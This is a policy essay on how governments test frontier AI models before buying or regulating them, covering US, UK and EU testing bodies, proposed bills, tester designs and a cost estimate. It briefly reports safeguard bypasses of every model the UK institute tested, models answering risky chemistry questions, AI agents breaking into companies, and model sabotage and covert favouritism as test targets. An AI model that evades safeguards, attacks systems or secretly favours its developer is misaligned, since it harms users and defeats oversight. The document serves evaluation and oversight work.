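The threshold measures a model's skill at hacking, not whether it is safe. A model could fall well below it and still give dangerous advice about chemistry or wrong answers about benefits. The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators of services such as rural hospitals get access to covered models, where appropriate, to defend their networks. Some buyers might therefore treat the label as a recommendation.

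Thirty days is about twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1, but it is a short time to test a model on long tasks. Completing 30,000 ten-hour trials in 30 days would require more than 400 copies of the model running day and night. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the process could miss important models if major developers stayed out or the government defined covered models too narrowly. It also noted that the order relies on existing budgets. The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role. People who spoke to the Journal said some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

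In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) questioned whether the process was truly voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service, the same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking skills. A company that saw this may not feel free to refuse a test.

The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the framework to recent cases in which AI agents had broken into companies. But the White House didn't release the document or say how it would score models or when testing would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing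 framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News asked about it.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense. There is less reason to hide which companies take part or what the government does after a bad result.

Later that month, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary pact. By November, the administration hadn't explained how it would check whether they were doing it.

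### Testing tools for agencies that buy AI

USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI models, could help a housing agency find out whether a chatbot gives its residents correct answers, which the executive order won't do. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help GSA develop ways to measure how well and how securely models perform in agencies' real work. The agreement, described in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), covers guidelines for testing before launch and tools for checking performance afterwards.

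More than 25 federal agencies were using USAi by June, and GSA planned to add another 16 by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026). Agencies can use it to review risks and compare models without building their own test systems. For example, an agency could put the same 300 questions about benefits to every model on the platform, though its staff would still have to write the questions and judge the answers.

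GSA also decides which models are available on the platform. After it removed Anthropic's products in February, agencies could no longer compare Claude with its rivals there.

The platform has been free for agencies, but GSA planned to start recovering its costs in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. A small agency could then pay more to test an AI assistant than the $1 it paid for the assistant.

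In July 2026, NIST launched another programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in a different division from CAISSI. It works much like NIST's facial recognition tests. An organisation supplies a private dataset and a task, developers submit their models, and NIST runs them without releasing the data. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty.

Anyone who accepts the rules can take part. Several cities could pool 2,000 real questions about housing benefit and find out how different models score, without setting up a laboratory. They might wait a long time, though, because AITE plans to accept very few new tests in its first phase. It opened with results from a single model and three tests, which NIST's *FAQs* list as covering quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genetic data and events in videos. NIST warns that scores on these tests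 shouldn't be expected to carry over to other tasks.

Participation in AITE is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can stay away unless buyers require bidders to have one. Agencies that prefer to design their own tests can use a four-stage method that NIST published in draft in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the method.

### When a government supplier writes the test

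CAISSI also develops tests with companies. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon and has designed AI tests for the department, released the first benchmark (a standard set of questions for comparing models) from its partnership with the centre. DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, including designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemistry experts wrote questions that either an honest researcher or someone with harmful plans might plausibly ask.

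*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, and that the best reached about 67%. The models often recognised that a question could be used for harm, but usually answered it anyway. Their ratings of each question's risk agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose scores rose from about 32% to about 48% when a model helped them.

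A high accuracy score shows that a model is good at this kind of chemistry. A vendor could cite the 67% as proof of its model's scientific skill, and a critic could cite it as proof of danger. Answering the questions isn't clearly a fault either, because each one could have an honest use. The 16-point improvement is more direct evidence about risk, but the participants already knew some chemistry, so it doesn't show how much a model would help a complete novice. It also doesn't show whether someone who answers more questions correctly could make a weapon.

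The government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject, according to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Government experts also advised on the test's scope and question categories, but Scale evaluated the models and published the results.

As in its Pentagon work, Scale has interests that could conflict with this role, including its own AI products, its training-data business and its ties to Meta. Fenkell said Scale had kept the questions out of models' training data, which a fair test requires. But people at Scale know the questions, so a buyer would want to know whether any of them also work on a model that the benchmark tests.

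There is no evidence that Scale biased the test. Its incentives also differ from Evolv's. Evolv wanted a reassuring report on its scanner, whereas a company that sells testing can gain from worrying results, since they create demand for more tests. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in other subjects.

The partnership is a cooperative research agreement signed in February 2025. Under such agreements, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner, so Scale presumably hopes to gain expertise, publicity and later contracts. CAISSI cheaply gets a test that it might otherwise struggle to afford. Fenkell thinks the government should interpret the results and make the policy decisions. That division of work is sensible if the government has enough chemists to judge whether the questions are good.

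Oddly, CAISSI's own model reviews stayed private while a company that sells to the government published scores for about 30 models on DualChem, a test the centre had helped shape.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose minister answers to Parliament. Companies voluntarily give it models to test, often before release. It isn't a regulator, so it can't force them to hand over a model or stop them from selling one.

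By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models. That month, it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that this was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

This was encouraging news about the industry, but it gave buyers little help in choosing a product because AISI didn't name the two models. AISI's first published results, in May 2024, had identified models only by colours. Companies may have been more willing to cooperate if a bad result wouldn't embarrass them. AISI's 2026 research on malicious code was more useful to buyers because it gave separate figures for Mythos 5, other Claude models and GPT-6 Astra.

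The British government also wants to do business with these companies. In February 2025, it signed a memorandum with Anthropic about using AI in public services, and announced it on the same day that it changed AISI's name from the AI Safety Institute. In July, it signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI, covering public services, investment in data centres and closer work with AISI. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that it would help build an assistant for jobseekers on the government's website.

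The memorandums aren't binding contracts, but the department that signed them also runs AISI, and a damaging report could embarrass a minister who has just praised the company. AISI depends on the companies' goodwill too, because the companies can withdraw their cooperation.

The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. AISI published its account of Mythos 5 attacking a real software project, and acknowledged its own mistakes, while the government was working with Anthropic. This doesn't rule out pressure on reports that were never published.

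AISI's work also leaves out much of what buyers need to know. When the government renamed the institute, it said AISI would concentrate on serious security risks and wouldn't focus on bias. A council that wants to know whether a housing chatbot treats Polish speakers fairly would have to find another tester.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office can demand access that the American and British bodies have to request. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. If a company's documents don't show whether it is following those rules, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, especially after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

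For these evaluations, the AI Office can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing. The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. A company with €50 billion in turnover could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission can also make a company reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw its model.

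The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties did. It is too early to tell how willing the Commission is to use them, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Before August 2026, the AI Office relied largely on cooperation and on a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, which commits them to assessing the serious risks of their most capable models and reporting to the office. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

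The AI Office also needs people who can run the tests. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on policy or on promoting the use of AI. That year, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with evaluating risks such as chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI. Some bidders may also want work from AI companies, but because the Commission chooses and pays these testers, they have less reason to please the company whose model they examine.

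Public buyers may see little of what the AI Office learns. The office has to protect trade secrets, and companies send it their full risk reports under the code without having to publish them. A Spanish city might learn of a serious problem with a model only after the Commission acted against its developer.

The European Commission has less reason than the White House to protect frontier companies, because most of them are American. But it has to consider how Washington will react. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to US technology companies. The Commission may be less willing to use its legal right to test models if doing so could start a trade dispute.

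## What testing capacity would governments need?

A government has adequate testing capacity if it can check a supplier's safety claim before buying and act on the answer. That takes six things:

1. The tester needs skilled staff, including chemists and biologists as well as programmers. Without them, a government has to use the supplier's questions or rely on another company to write some.
2. It needs computing power and secure facilities. Testing a model on tasks that last ten hours uses a lot of computer time, and tests about weapons can involve classified information.
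3. It needs a legal right of access to the version that officials will use and, for some tests, to a version without safeguards or to the model's weights and training records. A company can withdraw voluntary access when the results start to look bad.
4. Its money must not depend on the company it tests. In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest under a package of changes that stopped factories from choosing and paying them.
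5. It must be free to publish at least the results. Otherwise each buyer has to repeat the work, and outsiders can't tell whether a minister has toned down a finding.
6. Somebody must have the power to stop a purchase or attach conditions, such as a limit on the number of users. This needn't be the tester. It may be enough to forbid agencies from buying a model that failed until a senior official has publicly explained why.

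### Which tests should a government write itself?

A government doesn't have to develop every test itself. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest first identifying who could develop a particular test, based on factors such as expertise, cost and access to classified information, and then choosing among them by who would be quickest and whose interests are close enough to the public's.

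| What the test looks for | Who should develop it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | Government bodies | Testers may need classified information and deep access to the model |
| Help with biological weapons from unclassified information | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly the companies too | Few people have the skills, and nobody is sure which kinds of help matter most |
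| Help with hacking, using only the model's outputs | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly the companies too | There is expertise inside and outside government, and testers don't need deep access |

Before relying on a company's test, Thurnherr and colleagues would ask whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work, and how long that would take. If a supplier wrote 500 questions about laboratory chemistry, government chemists could check the questions and answers in a few weeks. They would find it much harder to check the supplier's claim that it had tried its best to get dangerous help out of the model, so they should do that testing themselves.

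Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest making developers register some of their internal safety tests in advance, which would make it harder to publish only the best run.

Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that develop these tests and could benefit from the funding it recommends. But the paper gives a good reason for funding several groups, which is that a government's testing body can lose its budget, as DOT&E did in 2025.

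### Five ways to organise the testers

None of the main designs meets all six requirements without help.

| | Government laboratory | Federally funded research centre | Evaluator answering to Congress | Private testers, assigned at random | Government testers inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Hard to recruit on government pay | Already has many | Would have to recruit | Can pay market salaries | Hard to recruit, with a team for each company |
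| Computing and secure facilities | Good, if funded | Already has secure sites | Would have to build or borrow | Varies by firm | Can use the company's |
| Right of access | Needs a law | Needs a law | Needs a law | Needs a law | Needs a law, but could be the deepest |
| Money independent of the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a pooled fee | Yes |
| Freedom to publish | Weak if a minister controls it | Sponsor may decide | Probably the strongest | Depends on the licence | Company secrets make it difficult |
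| Power over purchases | A law could grant it | None | None | None | A law could grant it |

A government laboratory is the simplest design. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that there are only about five frontier companies, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would make developers submit their most powerful models to a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The department already has very powerful computers and staff cleared to work on nuclear weapons. But any laboratory inside a department is exposed to political control, and CAISI has already had to stop publishing its model reviews.

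Federally funded research centres are outside organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using them as assessors under Executive Order 14409, because the order lets the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The paper's candidates include centres run by MITRE, MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. According to the paper, an extra assessor would add time and expense, but this would be manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure sites and technical staff.

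However, these centres depend on their sponsors. IDA's work for DOT&E stopped abruptly in the 2025 cuts. The Pentagon is also a large buyer of frontier AI, so another department might be a better sponsor. Under the proposal, federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP. FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's GCC High shows that an assessor's doubts may carry little weight by the time that decision is made.

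Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), want an evaluator outside the executive branch. Executive agencies have good reason to check whether a model secretly favours its developer or a foreign government, but much less reason to check whether it favours the officials they work for. The proposal would assign this work to an existing congressional agency or to a revived Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress closed in 1995. In another version, FAI suggests the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and warns that officials who get access to check a model can use the same access to influence how it behaves.

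An evaluator like this would probably be the freest to publish bad news, although members of Congress also have favourites. It probably couldn't block a purchase, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give executive powers to an official it can remove. It might work best as a check on the executive's own testers, repeating a random sample of their tests and adding new questions. It could also cover many offices at once, since they largely use the same few commercial models.

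Supporters of private testers stress flexibility. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. King, also of FAI, likes the idea of licensing private testers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which promotes this approach, says licensed testers would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licences for bad work.

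A tester with only five possible clients risks losing much of its income if it upsets one of them, so it is especially important that companies don't choose their own testers. Each company could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could assign testers at random for two or three years, long enough to learn how the company works. Nobody has tried this with frontier AI, and at first there may be too few good testers for random assignment to make much difference.

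### Three bills and who would do the testing

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The main idea of one is to have testers inside companies.

| Proposal | Who tests | Standard for release | Status on 4 December 2026 |
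|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Each advanced model needs approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version published, but not law |

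The SAFE AI Act would give testers the best access. They would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, so they could find problems months earlier than a tester who gets a finished model for ten days. Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, says it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

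Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may become less critical over time, as they come to share the staff's views or hope for a job at the company. US nuclear regulators, who station inspectors at power plants, rotate them to address a similar risk. Evaluators who use the company's computers may also reveal their test questions to it. A second team elsewhere could withhold some questions, but it would need its own computers to keep them fully secret.

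Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, by which time companies may have replaced all of today's models. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, but until the evaluators were in place, those orders would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere.

Detailed rules for private testers can still leave a conflict of interest. Under the July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which has since been revised, large developers would have hired an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans. Developers couldn't have made payment depend on the result, and neither side could have had a financial interest in the other.

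The largest developers would also have needed a licensed verification organisation to judge whether those plans were good enough. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the organisation would have had access to unredacted records at any time and would have had to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The GAO would have reported every year on whether these organisations were independent of the AI industry.

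These rules would stop a company from paying extra for a good result, but the company would still choose its tester. The July text let the regulator charge developers a fee to fund a public register. Congress could extend that fee to cover testing and let the regulator assign the testers.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers can choose any auditor they like, the requirement will have the same weakness as the July bill.

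Suppliers are trying to shape the law as well. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suggested it might make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Lawmakers should hear from companies that understand the technology, but a company that drafts the rules for its own tests is in much the same position as Evolv was when it drafted the scoring criteria for its scanner.

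It is unclear whether any of these bills will pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### A rough budget

Suppose a national tester covers five companies that each release four new models or major updates a year. It tests each of the 20 releases in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, hacking, sabotage by the model itself, and ordinary government work. If each area takes four people six weeks per release, running the tests takes 2,400 weeks of work a year, or about 55 full-time staff.

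| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 55 people at $350,000 each, including overheads | $19 million |
| Writing tests and building simulated environments | 55 people | $19 million |
| Security, computing, legal and publishing staff | 30 people | $11 million |
| Computing for long tasks | 600 ten-hour runs per area for each release, at $30 an hour | $18 million |
| Computing for short questions | 30,000 questions per area for each release, at 20 cents each | $1 million |
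| Studies of how much a model helps people | Eight studies at $1.5 million each | $12 million |
| Secure facilities | A share of building and running costs | $10 million |
| Total | | $90 million |

These figures are guesses, and the total could easily be half or double. If companies released twice as many models, the cost would rise to about $128 million even if only the number of test runs and the staff to run them changed. The UK's AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million, which suggests the estimate is at least plausible.

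The total also depends on how much certainty the government wants. If a model completed all 600 long tasks in an area without a failure, its failure rate on such tasks could still plausibly be as high as 0.5%. Getting that figure down to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs without a failure, which would bring the cost of computing for long tasks alone to $900 million a year. Some of that money would probably be better spent on deeper access to the model.

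CAISSI's $10 million would cover about a ninth of this budget. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre (then called CAISI) in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an earlier House draft would have authorised $100 million a year and moved the centre out of NIST.

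Compared with what governments spend on AI, $90 million looks affordable. It is about 11% of the combined $800 million ceiling on the Pentagon's four frontier AI agreements of 2025, although the Pentagon may never spend the full amount. It is also a quarter of the average yearly value of the Army's NGC2 contract, if the Army spends the full $1.8 billion over five years. DOT&E cost about four times $90 million before the cuts.

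Companies could pay for the testing instead of taxpayers through a pooled fee, which would be $18 million each if split equally. The July FRONTIER Act's top tier covered only developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, so the fee would be at most about 0.5% of their average yearly spending.

### Delay, scarce experts, leaks and politics

A government that is only deciding what to buy can test a model for six weeks without holding up its public release. It can delay its own purchase or start with a small pilot on low-risk work. Six weeks is still a long wait when the developer may replace the model in three months. Testers could shorten the wait by starting with an unfinished version and then rechecking whatever changed, and they could give minor updates a shorter test.

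A compulsory test before public release is more disruptive because everyone has to wait, including security teams that could use a better model to find flaws in their own systems. Lawmakers can limit the wait with a deadline, but this weakens the test if the tester is understaffed. The Institute for Security and Technology found this problem in a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if CAISI hadn't finished testing it in time. An agency buying a model could set the opposite rule and wait until the test is complete.

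Finding 140 suitable people may be harder than finding $90 million, because AI companies can pay the best researchers much more than $350,000. The UK has shown that a government can hire more than 100 technical staff for this work. Licensing private testers might attract more people through higher pay, but it wouldn't create more experts on nerve agents in the short run, and each competing firm would need some. A government could borrow specialists from AI companies if it kept them away from models made by their employer or its rivals.

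Giving testers more access also increases the risk of a leak. Stolen model weights could be worth billions of dollars, and a tester's notes might explain how to get around a model's safeguards. The July FRONTIER Act therefore let developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read documents on site. These terms resemble those Cybergenetics offered to the expert who wanted to inspect its DNA software. They are reasonable for weights, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to write a report that anyone else can check. The auditor could instead keep notes in a secure room, and the regulator could decide which notes can leave.

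The most serious objection is probably that governments could use testing for political ends. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A bigger laboratory could give such an administration better excuses to punish companies it dislikes or help ones it favours.

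Clear procedures would make this harder. ARI wants a fair and clearly defined process for restricting a model. The July FRONTIER Act included one for emergencies. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the commerce secretary made a fresh finding of danger. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and Congress would receive a copy. For purchases, the government could publish its criteria before testing and give the supplier written reasons if its model failed. It could also put the testers and the officials who buy models in different departments, and let GAO re-check some of the results.

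### What small countries and cities can share

A small country can't afford $90 million a year, and a city has no reason to test whether the model behind its housing chatbot could help someone build a chemical weapon. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could pool research and specialise. Institutes in countries with frontier companies might do the tests that need deep access and share the findings with other countries' institutes.

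A small country could offer tests in its own language in return for a larger country's test results, since safeguards that work in English may fail in Estonian. It would need to make sure the larger country's agreements with AI companies allow this sharing. It would also have to trust results it can't reproduce, which would be easier if two foreign institutes tested the same model separately or if one of its own experts took part.

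Cities mainly need to know whether a product does its job. If 40 cities each wrote 50 questions based on real enquiries about housing benefit, a joint team would have 2,000 questions that it could keep secret, put to every vendor's chatbot and partly replace each year. If this cost $400,000 a year, each city would pay $10,000.

With a larger set of questions, governments can also measure how well a chatbot serves smaller groups. If 5% of residents' questions are in Spanish, one city's 50 questions would include only two or three of them, while the shared set would include 100. A score of 80% on those 100 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is small enough to spot a serious problem. Each city would still need to add some questions about its own rules.

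The GovAI Coalition would be a natural organiser, because it could add the scores to its registry of fact sheets. Its members would need contracts that let them test the products and share the results. They could also agree to publicly explain any decision to buy a chatbot that scores below a set level. A vendor would find it much harder to ignore 40 cities that might all refuse to buy than one city's complaint about its Spanish answers.
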